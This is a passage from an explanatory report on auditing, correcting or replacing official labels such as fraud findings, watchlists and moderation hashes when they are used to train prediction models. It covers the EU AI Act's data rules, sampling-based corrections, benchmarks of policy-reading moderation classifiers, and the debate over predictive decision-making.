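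Public registers let outsiders see some of this information. The entry for Amsterdam's Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register is fairly detailed about the model's purpose, its inputs, the staff who check its results and the city's impact assessments. Its only information about the labels is that the city trained the model on "historical data". It doesn't identify who decided that an application was worth investigating, or on what grounds.

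The entry also shows how a register can go out of date. The city last updated it in September 2025, and it lists the model as no longer in use. But it still lists as an advantage that the model is better than staff at picking out applications worth investigating, even though the model did no better in a pilot that ended almost two years before that update. A register would be more useful if agencies had to add the results of trials as well as the plans.

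The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs the shared database of terrorist images and videos, has re-examined some of its labels. GIFCT (2022) asked several member companies to check random samples of hashes they had added. The samples included hashes of content from groups on the UN sanctions list, hashes of attack footage, and hashes that another member had questioned. The companies reported no significant quality errors. They found a very small number of wrong labels and an even smaller number of items that did not belong in the database, and they corrected or removed them.

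This is a real check, but outsiders can't do much with the result. GIFCT published neither the sample sizes nor the error rates, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval. The companies assessed their own work, and GIFCT could not check their answers because it holds only the hashes and has no access to the original images. A sample from the database also can't show which terrorist videos were never added. The Oversight Board's proposal for regular audits of Meta's list of dangerous organisations has the same limitation, because the audits are meant to remove entries that no longer belong.

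GIFCT also reports that members had given feedback on 34,014 hashes, about 1.6% of the total, and that 94% of those hashes had feedback confirming that they met the criteria. GIFCT warns against applying the 94% figure to the whole database, because members chose which hashes to comment on. In the sampling exercise, errors were slightly more common among hashes that had received feedback, which suggests that members' comments are a useful guide to where the mistakes are.

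### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will turn some of these checks into legal duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, contains the current text of Article 10(2). It requires developers to manage their training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose, and lists what this must cover. Three of its points bear directly on official labels:

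- Point (b) covers how the data were collected and where they came from. For personal data, it includes the original purpose of the collection.
- Point (c) covers preparation of the data, such as labelling, cleaning and updating.
- Point (d) covers the developer's assumptions, particularly about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent".

Point (d) may be the most valuable because it would require the benefits office to write down its assumption that an overpayment code indicates dishonesty, and somebody would probably object to that assumption. Other points require developers to check for possible bias and for gaps in the data. Article 15 also requires them to reduce feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release.

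Article 10(3) requires datasets to be free of errors "to the best extent possible" in view of the system's intended purpose. For the invented audit, this suggests counting 60% of the positive labels as correct if the office uses the model to find fraud, and 85% if it only wants to predict overpayments that claimants caused. However, Article 10 doesn't explicitly require a developer to re-judge a sample of labels or publish the results. A developer might comply by thoroughly documenting inaccurate labels, although regulators could interpret the duty to examine bias more strictly.

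These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in late 2025, and the European Union adopted an amending law on 8 July 2026. It left Article 10(2) unchanged and set new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | When Article 10 applies |
| --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III of the act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
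| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, help examine visa applications, or help public authorities grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. It is less clear whether it includes a model that only suggests which benefit claims to investigate. The act does not cover systems that governments use exclusively for national security or defence, so it would not apply to a model such as SKYNET.

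The last row matters most for official labels, because many of the systems that use them belong to public authorities. A benefits office that launched a high-risk model in 2026 and left it unchanged would not have to meet Article 10 until August 2030. Developers who want to comply early have little technical guidance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

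### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Agencies often object that an audit would reveal how they choose whom to investigate. This is a good reason to withhold the model's inputs and the details of individual cases, but a weaker reason to withhold how many files experts re-judged or what share of the labels they rejected. A fraudster gains nothing from learning that 60% of an office's fraud labels are right. The Dutch police experiment is a useful precedent for publishing such figures. The researchers never saw the images, because the material was illegal to share and the police system was confidential. Police staff checked the relevant parts of the paper for sensitive details, and the researchers could still publish the sample size, the method and the rates of agreement.

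Privacy is a harder problem, especially for the unlabelled sample. To find missed fraud, the office would have to examine the finances of people whom nobody suspects, most of whom have done nothing wrong. It can reduce the intrusion by choosing people at random, starting with records it already holds, and collecting no more evidence than it needs. It could also promise not to penalise anyone for what the audit finds, which would make cooperation easier but would be hard to defend if the auditors uncovered a large fraud. If the office lacks the legal power to make these checks, it should admit that it doesn't know how much fraud its labels miss.

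Checking whether labels are worse for certain groups may also require sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. The 2026 law lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. They must not give other parties access to the data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The ban on access protects people's privacy, but it may prevent an outside auditor from checking the result.

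The time an audit takes depends mostly on the unlabelled claims. If two experts spend two hours each on every positive claim, 200 positives take 800 hours. If each unlabelled claim takes five hours because someone has to gather new evidence, 2,000 of them take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people. The office can review the positives first and stop if the results are bad enough to rule out the intended use. Otherwise, it can spread the unlabelled sample over several years, or take more claims from the groups where it expects to find missed fraud and give each of those claims less weight in the total.

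An audit can also avoid having three people read every file. Many of the experts whom Rottier and colleagues interviewed wanted more reviewers for difficult material and fewer for obvious cases, partly because each extra review exposes another person to distressing images. Suppose two experts read all 200 positives and a third reads only those on which they disagree. At the 10.6% disagreement rate of the blind police reviews, the third expert would read about 21 files, bringing the total to about 421 readings instead of 600. However, nobody would recheck files on which the first two experts had made the same mistake. Sending the third expert a random 20 of the agreed files as well would give the auditors a rough idea of how often that happens.

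## When to keep, replace or drop an official label

An audit may show that 40% of an office's fraud labels are wrong, but the developer still has to decide what to do about them. Discarding the labels often means paying people to relabel the cases, and the new labels may be no better.

### The case for official labels

A caseworker is trained in the published law she applies and can ask a claimant for missing payslips. If she makes a mistake, the claimant can appeal. A paid annotator often works from a short guide, sees only what is in the file, and never hears from the person it describes.

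Hiring a second annotator doesn't necessarily remove bias. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated pairs of annotators who tended to make mistakes on the same ambiguous items. Combining their labels left a large bias, because neither could correct an error both made.

An official label is also the right one when the task is to predict the official act, such as which companies a government will sanction next. If experts relabelled past cases by how dangerous each company was, the model would become worse at predicting sanctions.

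The argument doesn't apply to the condition behind the act. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give the example of medical images with signs of disease that doctors can't see. Doctors label those images healthy, so a model trained on their labels won't learn the signs.

### Secret lists and decisions without appeal

Wang and colleagues argue that people can properly contest an automated decision only if they get an explanation, can see the data about them, and have an accessible way to get mistakes corrected. Official labels differ greatly in how well they meet this standard. A borrower can usually see a missed payment in her credit file and dispute it. A refused visa applicant in Canada gets written reasons, but a court review is expensive. Someone on the US terrorist watchlist generally can't confirm that they are on it.

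Appeals correct only some wrong labels. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 findings, of which 200 are wrong. If 60 of the people wrongly accused appeal and win, and the agency corrects its records, 140 of the remaining 940 findings are still wrong, or about 15%. On a secret list with the same initial error rate, the figure stays at 20%. If most people who appeal can afford a lawyer, the remaining errors will fall mainly on poorer people. An appeal improves the training data only if the data is updated with the result, which didn't happen in Irena's case.

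Governments have a reasonable argument for keeping some lists secret, since a warning could help a suspect escape. But that argument isn't evidence that the entries are accurate, so a developer has less reason to treat a secret list as a record of what people did.

### Predicting several outcomes together

A benefits office has no direct record of dishonesty, but it may have several related records, such as overpayment codes, findings of forged documents, and whether claimants reported their next change of income on time. A developer can train one model to predict all three, using mostly the same internal calculations for each. Patterns that help with all three then have more influence than patterns that help with only one. Staff also get three separate scores, so they can see when a claimant is likely to be overpaid but unlikely to forge anything.

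This method assumes that the outcomes have a common cause close to the construct and that their errors come from different sources. If every record depends on whom the same investigators chose to check, the model may just learn their habits more thoroughly. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each outcome.

### Treating the construct as hidden

A developer can instead treat the official label as a noisy measurement of the hidden outcome it stands for. One part of the model predicts that outcome, and another predicts how likely anyone is to record it. Guerdan and colleagues call the link between the outcome and its recorded proxy a measurement model.

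As with positive-unlabelled data, the records alone usually aren't enough to separate how common a problem is from how often people report it. Ten complaints about potholes could come from a neighbourhood with 20 potholes where residents report half of them, or from one with 100 where they report a tenth.

Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, used inspections to tell such cases apart in New York. They combined 9.6 million residents' complaints about 139 types of problem with about a million city inspections, which covered five of those types. They excluded inspections that complaints had probably triggered. Their model predicts a condition r for each neighbourhood and type of problem, and calculates the chance of a complaint as

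P(complaint) = σ(αr + θ·X).

Here X describes the neighbourhood's residents, and σ converts any number into a probability. Where inspectors have measured r, the model can estimate how strongly the condition (α) and the residents' characteristics (θ) each affect complaints.

The researchers trained the model on 18 months of data and tested it on the next six. Its predicted conditions had a correlation of 0.53 with the inspection results, compared with 0.10 for a model trained only on complaints. But the complaints-only model was better at predicting complaints, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.24. A developer who tested both models on complaint records would therefore have chosen the complaints-only model, even though it was worse at predicting street conditions.

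Balachandar and colleagues acknowledge that real complaints probably depend on more than the formula includes. For types of problem without inspections, the model uses the average α and θ from the other types. This could fail if people have different reasons for reporting noise than for reporting rats. Using the averages did help in a test with artificial inspection scores, but the researchers had generated those scores from the same formula. Complaints were most useful when real inspections were scarce and complaints were a good guide to conditions, as with rats.

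To use this method, a benefits office would need its own equivalent of the inspections, such as random checks of claims. If those checks were biased, the model would treat the bias as part of the true condition.

### Correcting the total with a random sample

Once independent experts have judged a random sample of cases, as in the audit, the office can use their judgments to correct its figures for all the others. In a simple version, each case gets the value

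L + (R/π)(J − L),

where L is the official label and J is the experts' judgment. R is 1 if the case is in the sample and 0 if it isn't, and π is the chance of being in the sample.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are labelled as fraud, and experts judge 1,000 claims chosen at random, so π is 0.1. They reject the fraud label on 20 claims and find 30 frauds among the claims without it. Each correction represents ten claims, so the estimated number of frauds is 500 − 200 + 300, or 600, with a range of about 470 to 730 from sampling error. A claim whose fraud label the experts rejected gets the value 1 + 10(0 − 1), or −9, which is meaningful only as part of the total and can't be used to judge the claimant.

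Experts are expensive, so Chew and Williams developed a version in which annotators label the whole sample and an expert adjudicator reviews a random part of it. They tested it on about 116,000 comments by Wikipedia editors, estimating how much less likely logged-in editors were to make personal attacks. They treated the estimate based on a separate panel of crowdworkers' labels as the correct answer.

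When the researchers treated the labels from software or from one or two annotators as correct, the estimated association was about a quarter too weak. The 95% confidence intervals missed the correct value in all 200 runs. Revealing the panel's answers for about 2.5% of the comments reduced the average error almost to zero. Combining those answers with the annotators' labels cut the typical error in a single run from 0.098 to 0.083, so imperfect labels were still useful once the researchers had a way to correct them.

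Because the panel also consisted of crowdworkers, the experiment tests the correction but not whether crowdworkers recognise personal attacks. The method requires the office to know each case's chance of selection, and every kind of case must have some chance, including those on which the annotators agree. Any bias the adjudicators have will also affect the results. The sample must include cases labelled 0, as the application in *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) illustrates: fixing the missed cases removed all of the bias, while fixing the false positives removed none.

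### Keeping list lookup separate from prediction

Wang and colleagues distinguish software that applies an existing rule from software that works out a rule from past examples. Sanctions screening applies an existing rule, while predicting from the sanctions list requires working one out. A bank that mixes the results can get both tasks wrong.

Suppose a bank assigns 1 to customers on a sanctions list and 0 to everyone else, averages this number with each customer's predicted risk, and blocks payments from anyone who scores above 0.6. A listed customer with a predicted risk of 0.1 scores 0.55, so the bank illegally accepts the payment. If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.45, it blocks that customer, but it also blocks an unlisted customer with a predicted risk of 0.95, who scores 0.475, as though a government had sanctioned her.

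The bank should store the two results in separate fields and attach legal consequences only to the lookup. The lookup requires an up-to-date list and reliable identifying details, and the prediction requires a separate label based on conduct. Separating them won't help if the list is out of date, or if staff treat a high predicted risk as almost the same as being listed.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

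When a rule changes, labels made under the old rule become a poor guide, even though they were correct at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a language model that takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a decision with its reasoning. A conventional classifier infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer edits the written policy instead. A platform could therefore replace a rule like Meta's old one on "shaheed" without anyone rereading the old posts.

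Creating this kind of model still involved labels. OpenAI trained an internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b classified 46.3% of test items correctly under every policy supplied, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking. This measure is strict. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would score 48%. On an older moderation dataset, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had an F1 score of 82.9%. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

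Official rules often have exceptions, which cause particular trouble. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to identify every rule that a conversation broke. The policies contained independent rules, rules with exceptions and conditions, or similar rules using invented concepts. The table shows how often each system found exactly the right set of broken rules.

| System | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
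| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These models date from June 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The last row suggests that much of the smaller model's difficulty came from combining rules, since it did far better when the researchers asked about each rule separately and supplied the relevant context. A common mistake was to match keywords, for example by treating a claim the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it had endorsed.

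A model may also apply its own idea of what is harmful instead of the policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao tested this in *LPG* (2026) by taking content that broke a rule, deleting that rule from the policy, and asking for a new verdict. The correct verdict was then "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model designed for custom policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases, while a smaller general model that reasoned before answering changed its verdict in 82%. Reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. The researchers' own system, LPG-4B, averaged 84.5% accuracy across several benchmarks after training on 40,000 labelled records.

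Models are at serious risk of misreading legal terms, which often have an ordinary meaning too. A model might take "failure to report" to mean concealment, although the law in Irena's case also covers people who forgot. Adding a definition may not be enough. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, and found that definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than the decisions themselves. An explanation that cites the right definition is therefore weak evidence that the model applied it.

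Developers still need examples that people have judged to find such errors. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests models on the same image under policies that require different answers. A platform could run a similar test with posts that its old rule banned and its new one allows. But people may disagree about the right answers. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers reviewed cases in which models made different decisions under the policy of the social network Bluesky. Their agreement on which decision was better had a kappa of only 0.27.

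Some developers have gone back to using labelled examples to teach models how to interpret a policy. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) keeps an official hate speech policy fixed and learns a "playbook" that explains how to apply it, for instance by allowing posts that condemn bigotry. With one playbook, the average F1 across three categories was 68.35%. If the labels used to learn a playbook follow an old rule, the playbook may reintroduce that rule.

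None of these systems can supply facts missing from the file. A model can process all of a country's benefits law and still be unable to determine whether a claimant forgot about her son's wages or hid them.

### Should a prediction decide at all?

Even a perfect label doesn't settle whether an agency should base decisions on predictions about individuals. Wang and colleagues define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They identified 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and a child welfare tool in Allegheny County.

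"Against Predictive Optimization" argues that systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures fail by their own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. One of its seven reasons is that the label doesn't match what it is meant to measure. Others are that the training data often differ from the cases the system meets later, that many events in people's lives are hard to predict, and that errors fall unevenly on different groups. The paper also argues that people change their behaviour to get a better score, and that a proper appeals process uses up much of the money automation was supposed to save.

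Finally, an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. A college might correctly predict that a student will leave and offer her tutoring, which won't keep her if she is moving to another city. A court that sets higher bail because of a predicted risk of reoffending may make reoffending more likely.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of all seven problems in all eight cases. They conclude that such a system should count as illegitimate unless its developer can justify it. They expect more justification from governments, and from any developer when the stakes are high or people have no alternative. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday needs much less justification.

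Eight selected cases can't show that every such system fails, and some of the evidence comes from similar applications. But it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on developers, who have the data, rather than on the people they score. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions to help teams consider whether a prediction task is legitimate.

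The definition excludes models that imitate past decisions, such as Canada's visa sorting system, though Wang and colleagues don't thereby approve of them.

Defenders of prediction reply that human decisions rely on the same categories with less scrutiny. Wang and colleagues discuss Johnson and Zhang's version of this argument, which points out that agencies already rank people by crude rules, such as whether their income is below a certain line. Agencies seldom test whether these rules serve their purpose, and interest groups can lobby for a favoured category. Officials can be inconsistent and biased, and may never have to state their goals. Amsterdam, for instance, tested its welfare model for bias but still hasn't published its promised report on its caseworkers.

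Wang and colleagues answer that agencies could test their rules, and that simple formulas staff can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. They also suggest public categories that draw on predictions, and partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has a chance at a scarce benefit.

The reply shows that dropping a model isn't enough to make decisions fair. It is a weaker defence of any particular model, especially one trained on officials' decisions, because such a model learns their categories and can apply the same mistake to everyone at once. An agency should test its staff and its model on the same randomly chosen cases and compare both with judgments that neither produced. If the model does no better than the staff, the agency has little reason to use it.

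### Matching the response to the defect

Existing records sometimes already contain a better outcome to use as the label. For example, researchers replaced credit overclaims with total underreported tax in simulated audits. In other cases, the agency has to collect new evidence or stop using the label.

| Defect in the label | Response |
| --- | --- |
| None, because the task is to predict the official act | Keep the label and name it after the act |
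| It includes cases outside the construct, such as honest mistakes | Have experts separate the cases, or limit the score to what the label covers |
| Officials checked only some people | Judge a random sample that includes unchecked people, and use it to correct the estimates |
| The rule has changed | Relabel old cases, or use a policy-reading classifier and test it on newly judged examples |
| A legal list stands in for danger | Use the list for lookup and train any prediction on evidence of conduct |
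| People can't see or appeal the decision | Don't treat the label as proof of what they did |
| Another recorded outcome is closer to the goal | Replace the label |
| No available record is close to the construct | Drop the label and don't build the model |
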